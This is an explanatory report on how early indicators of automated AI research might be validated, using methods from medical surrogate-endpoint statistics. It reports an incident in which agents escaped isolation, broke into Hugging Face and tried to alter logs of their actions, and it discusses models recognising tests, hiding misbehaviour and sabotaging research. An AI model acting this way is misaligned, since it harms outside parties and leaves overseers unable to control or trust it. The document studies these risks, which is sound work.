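# Validating Early Indicators of Progress Toward Automated AI Research

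## Early indicators and the outcomes they stand in for

AI research automation is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to carry out parts or all of the research and development that produces AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide that work into four stages: choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. AI can take a small part in this or a large one. A researcher may ask a model for hypotheses and do everything else by hand, or a company may set teams of artificial researchers to work through all four stages. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

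Companies, governments and critics have to make decisions before the effects of automating AI research are clear, so they rely on early indicators such as test scores, surveys of researchers and counts of the work that AI does. An early indicator is a measure that people treat as evidence about a later outcome. Doctors and drug regulators have used such measures for decades and have sometimes trusted the wrong ones.

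### Models, agents and benchmarks

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and produce text or code on request. An agent is a model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works towards a goal over many steps. A research agent asked to speed up a training program might spend hours editing the code, running tests, reading error messages and trying again. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's PaperBench, for example, tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

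A benchmark score measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, but people usually want to use it to judge something else. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It is fairly safe to infer that the system can do textbook linear algebra, and anyone can check that directly. The claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is much harder to support, because reasoning is abstract and cannot be measured directly. Skill at real work is also hard to infer from a score. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which the research group tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capability index.

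Capability is what a system can do, and alignment is whether it does what the people responsible for it intend. A system can be very capable and still badly misaligned, as in an incident that Chan, Winter and colleagues describe. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own actions. Companies hope to automate research on both capability and alignment.

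### Two outcomes that are hard to see

The promise of automated capability research is that AI will speed up AI progress. An observer has to establish both that progress is faster and that AI is the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes both conditions in its safety policy. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that the company observe, or expect, capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and that the change be plausibly due to automation rather than to growth in computing power (compute) or other inputs.

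METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI research and development had accelerated at Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, its team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the sample includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings.

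The answer also comes late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on November 5, found it only plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15, nearly four months earlier, had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Some of the delay comes from the research itself, since it takes a long time to learn whether an algorithmic improvement made a model better, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

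Benchmarks are quicker, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that public ones cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development. Counts of automated work have a different weakness because they measure an input. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is now needed just to maintain the current pace. This is plausible because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and experiments need compute and data. Some tasks are also hard to automate, and training runs, which can take three months or more, may delay even a very fast research team.

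Chan, Winter and colleagues express part of this balance as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. It applies to a future in which AI does all the research, so that every software advance also enlarges the research workforce. If *r* is below 1, diminishing returns slow progress. If *r* is exactly 1, the pace is steady, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, based on historical data from three subfields of AI, are between 1.2 and 1.9. With no other bottleneck, values like these would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. However, the data are limited, and an estimate for full automation can't be used to work out how much the partial automation that companies have today speeds up progress.

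How much staff productivity would have to rise to double AI progress is disputed. Anthropic estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, whose title refers to an Anthropic model, rejects this estimate. If the gain means researchers working faster, Anthropic's estimate implies that they would have to work about 40 times faster, while Redwood guesses that about 5 times would be enough. Two informed parties can therefore agree on what researchers report about their productivity and still differ by a factor of eight on the speed-up needed to double AI progress.

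For automated alignment research, the true outcome is instead models that behave safely in use because of methods that AI developed. This is hard to test partly because failures can be rare. A model can pass many tests and fail only after millions of people have started using it. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern in medicine, where some side effects are nearly impossible to anticipate before a product reaches the public. Reports to an American database helped link COVID-19 vaccines to inflammation of the heart muscle, which led to a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17.

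Unlike vaccines, advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that tests may therefore underestimate misalignment. The models people worry about most also do not exist yet. The forum comment *I support the “focus on downstream tasks” pivot* concludes from this that, for risks from future AI, every task available now is a proxy. The commenter expects that future systems will be very expensive to evaluate and may be scheming against the people who evaluate them.

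### Association, forecast and surrogate

People who call an indicator good may mean that it rises with the outcome, that it forecasts the outcome, or that when an intervention changes it, the change predicts a change in the outcome. The intervention is whatever is being evaluated, such as a drug or a new research tool. People often confuse these claims, and the example of a school exam shows why they shouldn't.

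Suppose a school sets a mock exam in January and the real one in June. A teacher goes through last year's records and finds an association: pupils with high mock marks also did well in June. The teacher then uses this year's mock marks to forecast this year's results, and the forecasts turn out to be right to within a few points. Forecasting accurately is harder than finding an association in past records, because a new syllabus or different pupils could have changed the old pattern. Salaudeen and colleagues call the ability to predict later outcomes predictive validity.

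Now suppose the school buys a revision course, gives it to a random half of its classes, and wants to know in January whether the money was well spent. The classes that took the course score ten points higher on the mock exam. They will probably also do better in June if the course taught the subject, but they may not if it drilled old mock papers. The teacher's records can't show which happened, even if the forecasts based on them were accurate, because none of the pupils in them had taken the course.

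The school needs to know whether a gain in mock marks *that a course produces* predicts a gain in June. The mock is a surrogate only if this holds, because a surrogate is an indicator that can replace the outcome in judging whether an intervention works. The natural evidence would be the known effects of a series of earlier courses on both the mock and the June exam. Medical statisticians have built formal tests on this idea. The evidence also has limits, because a mock that was a good surrogate for courses that teach the subject may be useless for courses that drill students on the exam paper.

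Salaudeen and colleagues note that if a benchmark does not measure the capability an AI developer cares about, further training against it may become "teaching to the test".

### From medicine to AI research

The outcomes that count in drug development are how patients feel, function or survive, in the wording of the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*. A surrogate is a measure that developers expect to predict those outcomes. Bone density, for example, can stand in for fractures. Developers use surrogates because measuring the outcomes directly is slow and expensive. An extra year of a clinical trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025).

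The table applies these terms to AI research. It includes the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It also includes performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the performance gap between a weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes.

| Medicine | Automated capability research | Automated alignment research |
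|---|---|---|
| Patient | A developer's research programme | A model |
| Treatment | Giving researchers a new model, or letting agents do the research | An alignment method that agents devised |
| Surrogate, such as bone density | Benchmark score, time horizon | Alignment test score, PGR |
| True outcome, such as fractures or survival | AI progress that is faster because of AI | Safe behaviour in use |

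The comparison with drug trials is inexact in one important way. A drug trial can enrol thousands of patients, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and no one can randomly assign half of them to work without AI.

The Surrogate Science Project, which publishes on GitHub, has already drawn the comparison with medicine. It studies how to develop and validate proxies for high-stakes decisions, and its statement of purpose lists three AI practices as surrogacy problems: using language models as judges in place of human evaluators, testing safety methods on "model organisms" (models that researchers deliberately build with a flaw), and reading a model's written reasoning as a guide to its internal computation. The project describes surrogacy as "a species of causation not correlation", which is also the point of the revision course. The three repositories featured on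 its page all concern medicine, and the project has not yet shown there how to validate any of the AI proxies.

### Fourteen metrics for research automation

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics, the broadest list of candidate indicators. They group the metrics by whether the data would come from experiments, surveys, monitoring of daily operations, or an organisation's records and policies. They also name weaknesses in every metric.

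| Group | Metric | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. Scores on AI research tasks | Real projects have vaguer goals and messier feedback |
| | 2. Performance of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | Results depend on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
| | 3. Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Staged sabotage gives no rate for unprompted sabotage |
| | 4. Misalignment evaluations | Models may recognise the test |
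| | 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Several causes can produce the same fall |
| Survey | 6. Staff reports of AI use and productivity gains | Answers are subjective, and expectations shift |
| | 7. AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations |
| Operational | 8. How researchers divide their time | Company priorities also change it |
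| | 9. Share of AI-generated outputs with defects | Reviewers may miss errors of an unfamiliar kind |
| | 10. Incidents in which AI subverts real research | Systems that evade detection go uncounted |
| Organizational | 11. Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Funding and labour markets also move headcount |
| | 12. Division of compute among activities | Market demand also shifts it |
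| | 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Compute prices also move it |
| | 14. Actions AI may take, and the approval each needs | Practice may depart from the written rules |

No single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, so the proposal relies on combining them. A rise in compute's share of spending might reflect agents replacing staff or just a bigger training run, and the breakdown of compute by activity helps to tell which. Headcount can mislead on its own, because human labour may become more valuable shortly before full automation, and companies may then hire more people. Only the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score directly tracks the speed of AI progress, and it doesn't show whether AI, human researchers or larger training runs caused that progress.

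Several of the metrics instead track what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much people achieve. Oversight here means understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by checking AI-written code for errors. A company may have the staff and tools for more oversight but skip it to save money.

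Automation could narrow or widen the gap. Agents leave extensive logs and can free researchers to spend more time checking work. But they can also produce more code and experiments than anyone has time to review, and researchers who no longer do the work themselves lose the detailed knowledge that lets them spot mistakes. If AI's role in major decisions and the share of defective outputs both rose, that would be a worse sign than either rise alone. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because models' attempts to hide misbehaviour make it hard to know whether safety is improving.

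The paper proposes these metrics but does not test whether changes in them predict changes in AI progress, and it gives reasons to doubt that the relation is simple. Many of the metrics register automation only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation for fear of government intervention. The relation may also be highly nonlinear. Agents could take over nearly all research tasks while progress is still limited by one that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. The metrics would then show heavy automation even though progress had not accelerated. Once agents took over that last task, AI progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics hardly moved.

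## How medicine tests whether a surrogate can be trusted

Medical statisticians have been developing formal tests for surrogates since 1989, when Ross Prentice published the first criteria. All of these tests can give the wrong answer, and statisticians now know a good deal about when that happens.

The tests share a notation in which *Z* is the treatment (1 for a patient who gets the drug, 0 for one who gets a placebo), *S* is the surrogate and *T* is the true outcome. In a trial of an osteoporosis drug, *S* might be a patient's bone density after one year and *T* whether she breaks a bone within five. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, sort dozens of methods into two families. One follows the path from treatment to surrogate to outcome, and the other compares a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on the outcome.

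### Prentice's criteria

Most trials end with a test of the null hypothesis that the drug makes no difference. Prentice wanted a surrogate on which researchers could run that test and get an answer that is also valid for the true outcome. Statisticians usually break his definition into four conditions, where P(*T* | *Z*) means the probability of the outcome among patients on a given treatment:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
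2. The treatment affects the true outcome: P(*T* | *Z*) ≠ P(*T*).
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
4. Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The fourth condition, often written *T* ⊥ *Z* | *S* ("*T* is independent of *Z* given *S*"), is the most important. It requires women who end up with the same bone density to break bones equally often whether or not they took the drug. If the women on the drug break fewer bones, the drug must be protecting them in some way that bone density doesn't measure.

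Checking the conditions takes one trial that records all three variables for every patient. The trial must run long enough to show an effect on *T*, so the surrogate saves time only for the next drug. A trial also can't prove that the fourth condition holds. It can only fail to find a violation, and a small trial can easily miss one.

Comparing patients with equal bone density also undoes the randomisation, because a woman who reached a given density without the drug probably had stronger bones to begin with than a woman who needed the drug to reach it. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* attributes the problem to common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, which Prentice's model leaves out. Because of these common causes, adjusting for *S* in the analysis is not equivalent to controlling *S* by experiment.

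Even when the fourth condition holds exactly, the drug can harm many people. In *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct an example. In both arms of the trial, half the patients with a poor surrogate value do well, as do three quarters of those with a good value. The drug never makes a patient's surrogate worse, and no patient is harmed by having a better surrogate value. The drug raises the share of patients who do well by 3 percentage points, but 23.5% of patients would do well without it and badly with it.

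### Freedman's proportion of the effect explained

Prentice's fourth condition is all or nothing, and few surrogates capture the whole of a drug's effect. In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed measuring how much of it they do capture:

proportion explained = 1 − *β*<sub>S</sub> / *β*

Here *β* is the treatment's effect on *T*, and *β*<sub>S</sub> is the effect that remains after adjusting for *S*. Suppose a drug prevents 12 fractures per 1,000 patients, but only 3 per 1,000 when researchers compare patients with the same bone density. The proportion explained is 1 − 3/12, or 75%. Like Prentice's criteria, this measure requires data on all three variables from a single trial and is vulnerable to the problem of common causes.

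The proportion explained is also unstable, because it is calculated by dividing by *β*, which trials often estimate poorly. If the drug really prevented 4 fractures instead of 12, and adjusting for the surrogate still left 3 unexplained, the proportion would be 25% instead of 75%.

The more serious problem is that the "proportion" can exceed 100% when the treatment causes harm that the surrogate fails to capture. For example, a drug might prevent 12 fractures per 1,000 through its effect on bone density but cause 4 by making bone brittle. The total effect is 8 fractures prevented, and the effect after adjusting for bone density is −4, so the formula gives 1 − (−4/8), or 150%. A reader who assumed that a higher percentage meant a better surrogate would trust this result more than the accurate 75% above.

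### Association across many trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues approached the problem differently in 2000 by pooling many trials. For each trial *j* they fitted two equations:

*S* = *μ*<sub>j</sub> + *α*<sub>j</sub>*Z* + *ε*<sub>S</sub>
*T* = *ν*<sub>j</sub> + *β*<sub>j</sub>*Z* + *ε*<sub>T</sub>

The numbers *μ*<sub>j</sub> and *ν*<sub>j</sub> are the averages without treatment, *α*<sub>j</sub> is the treatment's effect on the surrogate in that trial, and *β*<sub>j</sub> is its effect on the true outcome. The *ε* terms are whatever makes an individual patient differ from the average of her group. In the simplest version, two measures follow:

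individual-level R² = the squared correlation between *ε*<sub>S</sub> and *ε*<sub>T</sub>
trial-level R² = the squared correlation between *α*<sub>j</sub> and *β*<sub>j</sub>

A high individual-level R² means that, within a treatment group, patients with denser bones have fewer fractures. A high trial-level R² means that drugs with larger effects on bone density also have larger effects on fractures, which is what someone choosing between drugs needs to know. In the school exam example, last year's marks could provide only the individual-level R², and estimating the trial-level R² would require data from a series of revision courses.

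A surrogate can predict patients' outcomes without showing whether a treatment will improve them. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a cancer treatment whose lethal side effects increase with the benefit it brings through the surrogate. Patients with better surrogate values still live longer, but improving the surrogate may not lengthen anyone's life. Weir and Taylor quote guidance for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence that warns against relying on patient-level association alone, especially from a single trial.

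#### A worked example with eight trials

Suppose eight trials of osteoporosis drugs, with invented results, measured both bone density and fractures.

| Trial | Effect on *S*: gain in bone density (percentage points) | Effect on *T*: fractures prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 11 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 8 | 19 |

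The average effects are 4.5 on *S* and 7.5 on *T*. Ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest squared misses, gives:

predicted fractures prevented = −6 + 3 × gain in bone density

The squared distances of the eight *T* effects from their average add up to 422, and their squared distances from the line add up to 44. The trial-level R² is therefore 1 − 44/422, or 0.90, so differences in the effect on bone density account for 90% of the variation in the effect on fractures. This estimate is imprecise because there are only eight trials, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.98.

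Weir and Taylor note that some bodies, including the German agency that assesses health care, have set cut-offs for an acceptable R², though they think context must matter too. In 2006, Burzykowski and Buyse offered a more practical measure, the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that allows a confident prediction of some benefit on the true outcome.

In the example the line crosses zero at a gain of 2 points. That is too low a bar, because a drug with a gain of 2 is as likely to cause fractures as to prevent them. The threshold has to allow for the scatter of trials around the line and for uncertainty about the line itself. For a new trial with a gain of *x*, the 95% prediction interval is:

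−6 + 3*x* ± 2.45 × 2.71 × √(1 + 1/8 + (*x* − 4.5)²/42)

The 2.71 is the typical miss, √(44/6), and 2.45 is the multiplier for 95% intervals with so few trials. The 42 measures how widely the eight gains spread around their average.

| Gain in bone density | Predicted fractures prevented per 1,000 | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −7 to 7 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 to 10 |
| 4.35 | 7 | 0 to 14 |
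| 6 | 12 | 5 to 19 |

The surrogate threshold effect is about 4.35 points, more than twice the gain at which the line crosses zero. If a new drug raised bone density by 3 points, a regulator could predict a benefit but couldn't be confident of it.

#### How the regression can mislead

The calculation treats each trial's results as exact, but they are estimates, and their errors tend to be correlated. If chance puts healthier patients in the drug arm, both bone density and fractures will look better there. Across trials, such errors can produce a strong correlation between the estimated effects on bone density and on fractures, even when none of the drugs has any effect.

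Online platforms have run into this problem with experiments on their users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Analysts can expose the bias by reshuffling who counts as treated in each experiment. The true effects are then zero, but the estimated effects on any two related measures still correlate strongly. Larger experiments reduce the problem. Analysts can also split each experiment's users at random into two halves and estimate the effect on *S* from one half and on *T* from the other, so that the errors are independent.

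Statistical validation is less reliable for a new kind of treatment. Suppose a ninth drug works through a different mechanism and raises bone density by 7 points, well above the threshold, but the new bone is brittle. The line predicts that the drug will prevent 15 fractures per 1,000, with an interval from about 8 to 22. Instead, the drug causes 10 additional fractures per 1,000. Adding this trial to the table cuts the trial-level R² from 0.90 to 0.23.

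The platforms' experts generally agreed that surrogates work well only among experiments of the same class. They also described how people make a surrogate unreliable by targeting it directly. Suppose past experiments that brought more users back after 7 days also brought more back after 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every 7 days, which would raise the 7-day return rate without giving anyone a reason to stay.

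### Principal surrogacy

In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin objected that Prentice's criteria do not guarantee what they called causal necessity: a treatment that leaves the surrogate unchanged should leave the outcome unchanged too. They started from the idea that each patient has two potential surrogate values, *S*(1) with the drug and *S*(0) without it, and two potential outcomes, *T*(1) and *T*(0). They grouped patients by their pair of surrogate values. *S* is a principal surrogate if, for every value *s*:

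P(*T*(1) | *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s*) = P(*T*(0) | *S*(0) = *S*(1) = *s*)

The drug must not change the rate of fractures among patients whose bone density it would not change. *Hard, harder, hardest* adds that the drug should ideally have some effect on fractures among patients whose bone density it would change. The treatment a patient gets does not affect her pair of values (her bone density with the drug and without it), so comparisons within a group of patients defined by those values keep the benefit of randomisation, which Prentice's comparison loses.

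Researchers never observe both values for the same person. For a woman in the drug arm, they see *S*(1) but not *S*(0). They have to fill in the missing value with assumptions, for example by predicting it from measurements taken before the trial.

The criterion can also be too easy to meet. A drug that raises every patient's bone density meets it automatically, because no patients fall into the groups where the condition applies. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) cites counterexamples by Pearl and Bareinboim in which one surrogate meets the criterion but is useless for prediction, and another predicts reliably but fails the criterion. Ma and colleagues found that meeting the criterion does not rule out hidden harm to individuals. In their second constructed case, the criterion holds and the drug again harms 23.5% of patients.

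### The surrogate paradox

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. This is the worst way for a surrogate to fail. In the best-known case, certain drugs for irregular heart rhythm harmed patients who took them.

Chen, Geng and Jia named the paradox in 2007 and illustrated it with a set of probabilities that Yin and colleagues reproduce. The table converts these probabilities into numbers for 1,000 patients in two groups that their doctors cannot tell apart.

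| | Group A (300 patients) | Group B (700 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good marker without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Good marker with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Chance of survival with a bad marker | 0% | 98% | |
| Chance of survival with a good marker | 98% | 99% | |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

The drug gives 622 more patients a good marker, and a good marker raises the chance of survival by an average of 30.1 percentage points across the 1,000 patients. Yet the drug results in 49 fewer survivors, not the 187 more that multiplying these two figures would predict. Nearly all the improvement in the marker occurs in group B, whose members survive almost regardless of it. In group A, survival depends heavily on the marker, and the drug makes the marker worse.

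The paradox has three sources. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes how VanderWeele turned them into questions for anyone considering a surrogate. One source is that the treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. For example, a drug might prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients by improving the marker but cause 15 by damaging the liver.

A surrogate can also mislead because of confounding, where a third factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a hormone slightly damages the heart, but people who exercise have more of it and live longer. People with high levels of the hormone would then tend to live longer, even though a drug that raised those levels would shorten their lives. More data on hormone levels and lifespan would not reveal this unless researchers also recorded exercise.

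The remaining source is what VanderWeele calls a lack of transitivity, where the treatment changes the surrogate in some people but the surrogate affects the outcome in others. This happens in the table, which also involves confounding because membership in group A or B influences both the marker and survival. The drug in the table has no side effects, so showing that a treatment works entirely through its surrogate isn't enough to establish that the surrogate can be trusted.

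Yin and colleagues worked out when the data can exclude the paradox. They assume that *S* and *T* are both yes-or-no variables and that nothing bypasses the surrogate. Write *γ* for the average causal effect of the surrogate on the outcome. The paradox is impossible if *γ* exceeds the smaller of these two quantities:

P(*S* = 0 | *Z* = 1) + P(*T* = 1, *S* = 1 | *Z* = 0)
2P(*T* = 1, *S* = 1 | *Z* = 0) + P(*T* = 0, *S* = 0 | *Z* = 0)

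In the example, 7.0% of patients on the drug have a bad marker, and 30.2% of those not on it have a good marker and survive. The first quantity is therefore 0.372, and the second is 0.624. Since *γ* is 0.301, below both, the drug correctly fails the test. A positive effect of the surrogate on the outcome is not enough to pass. The method still needs a trustworthy figure for *γ* from earlier research, which is hard to get when something unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome.

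### The surrogate index

Economists face the same delay as doctors when they study how schooling or job training affects people's later lives. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Their method uses two datasets. One is an experiment that records the treatment and the short-term measures but ends too early to record the outcome. The other is a set of older records with the short-term measures and the outcome but no information on treatment. The index is the average outcome in the older records for people with given short-term results *s* and background characteristics *x*:

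*h*(*s*, *x*) = E[*T* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*]

Researchers calculate the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the treated group with the control group. Suppose that, in a linear model fitted to the older records, each extra point in mathematics goes with a chance of finishing high school that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.6 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6, or 3.2 percentage points.

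The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that the treated and control groups differ only in the treatment, once researchers adjust for background characteristics. Randomisation satisfies this assumption. Surrogacy is Prentice's fourth condition applied to all the short-term measures together. Comparability means that the relationship between short-term results and outcomes is the same in the older records as in the experiment.

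Surrogacy is more plausible with several measures because together they can cover more of the routes by which a treatment works. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict purchases. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but clickbait also gets clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding the time visitors spend on the website would help distinguish the two kinds of advertisement. Athey and colleagues expect using several tests to reduce "teaching to the test" in the same way.

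They tested the index on a job-training programme in California whose long-term results they already knew. The programme had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Without using that result, they predicted it from early data, with three other Californian sites as the older records. Employment in the first six quarters alone gave an estimate of 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's effect was large at first and then faded. The index built from the same six quarters gave 6.1 points.

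The result depended heavily on the assumptions, though. Without the surrogacy assumption, the data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Without the comparability assumption, the range ran from a 7.6-point fall to a 19.4-point rise. Since the researchers had the full data, they could test both assumptions. With six quarters of measures, the surrogacy assumption passed its test, but the comparability assumption failed. The index still came close to the true effect, which is encouraging for job training, but nobody could have known that from the data available at six quarters, because the assumptions can't be tested with the two datasets alone.

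Confounding can bias estimates from the index, just as it can with any single surrogate. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that if an unmeasured factor raises both the short-term and long-term results, the index will overestimate long-term effects. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to extend the method to such cases.

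Online platforms offer a broader but mixed record. Simple surrogates often do well. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Experts found it hard to improve on the long-term measure taken over a shorter period. But two months is not very long, and exceptions can take much longer to appear. Facebook once switched off several quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years.

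In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, a music service, surrogate indices estimated from records alone were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. Most workshop participants therefore preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments. That requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and many organisations have too few. Even a handful is useful for checking an index built another way. The experts concluded that validating a surrogate index requires running at least some long experiments.

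### Using a surrogate in a new population

All these methods check a surrogate in studies where researchers measured the true outcome, but the surrogate is only useful in a new study where they haven't measured it. If the relation between the surrogate and the true outcome has changed by then, success in the earlier studies doesn't guarantee that the surrogate will work in the new one.

Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, ask how much the relationship between surrogate and outcome would have to change between studies to turn an apparent benefit into harm. They begin with one completed study and fit a curve in each arm that gives the average outcome for each surrogate value. They then generate many alternative curves that differ from the originals by a limited amount, and apply each pair to the new study's surrogate values to get a range of possible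 treatment effects. The "resilience probability" is the share of these effects that are negative. The name is confusing because a high value means that the paradox is likely.

With one earlier study, researchers have to choose for themselves how far the curves may stray. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate this from several completed trials. If the curves differed a lot from one trial to the next, the method lets them differ a lot in the new one. The estimate is then:

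*p̂* = (number of simulated effects on *T* below zero) / (number of simulations)

This is more informative than calling a surrogate "valid", because it applies to a particular new trial. But it assumes that the new trial differs from the old ones in the way that they differ from each other, which isn't true for a drug like the brittle-bone one above.

No one can see how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug, so many different patterns of individual benefit and harm fit the same trial data. The method in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers a set of these patterns and finds the use of the surrogate that performs best under the least favourable one. When the data are compatible with the surrogate pointing the wrong way, the score shrinks towards zero, which amounts to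 advice to ignore the surrogate. The method can also adjust for a new population with a different mix of ages or illnesses, provided that similar patients would respond in the same way in both populations. This caution makes predictions weaker when the surrogate is sound.

### Surrogates that AI models produce

Researchers now also use the predictions of AI models as surrogates. A model might use an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of heart failure years ahead. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) studies a design that applies such a model before and after treatment and takes the change in predicted risk as the treatment's effect.

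The paper lists six assumptions behind the design. Researchers can check some of them, such as whether treated patients' ECGs resemble those the model learned from. Another assumption, surrogacy, requires the treatment to change patients' risk in a way that shows up on an ECG and that the model has learned to recognise from untreated people. Researchers cannot check this without true outcomes from treated patients.

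A simulation shows that equally accurate predictions can yield very different estimates of a treatment's effect. Two hidden factors determine a simulated patient's outcome, and the treatment changes only one of them. In the first version, the model that predicts the outcome has good information about the treated factor and poor information about the other. The second version reverses this. The model's predictive accuracy is practically the same in both, with an R² of about 0.51. The treatment's true effect, calculated from the simulation's equations, is about 0.66. The model's estimate of that effect is off by 0.01 in the first version and too low by 0.53 in the second.

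The risk is smaller when AI only automates a measurement that experts already accept. For example, American regulators have approved an AI tool that reads tissue samples in trials of a fatty liver disease. A language model that grades answers in place of a human judge is closer to that tool, but an early test score meant to forecast an AI system's behavior years later is closer to the ECG.

Dean and colleagues recommend a correction that needs true outcomes for a small share of the treated patients. It measures the model's average error for those patients and for a sample of untreated ones, then adjusts the estimate by the difference between the two errors. With true outcomes for 5% of patients, the correction removed nearly all the bias in the simulation, even for the poor surrogate. It also gave an interval about 30% narrower than the true outcomes alone could give.

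They then tried the method on breast cancer patients who had taken either anthracyclines, which can damage the heart's structure, or trastuzumab, which can harm the heart by interfering with signalling between cells. Without correction, the same AI model estimated the harm from anthracyclines more accurately than the harm from trastuzumab. After correction with true outcomes from half the patients, its estimates for both drugs were consistent with those from long-term records.

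## Heart-rhythm and cholesterol drugs whose markers misled

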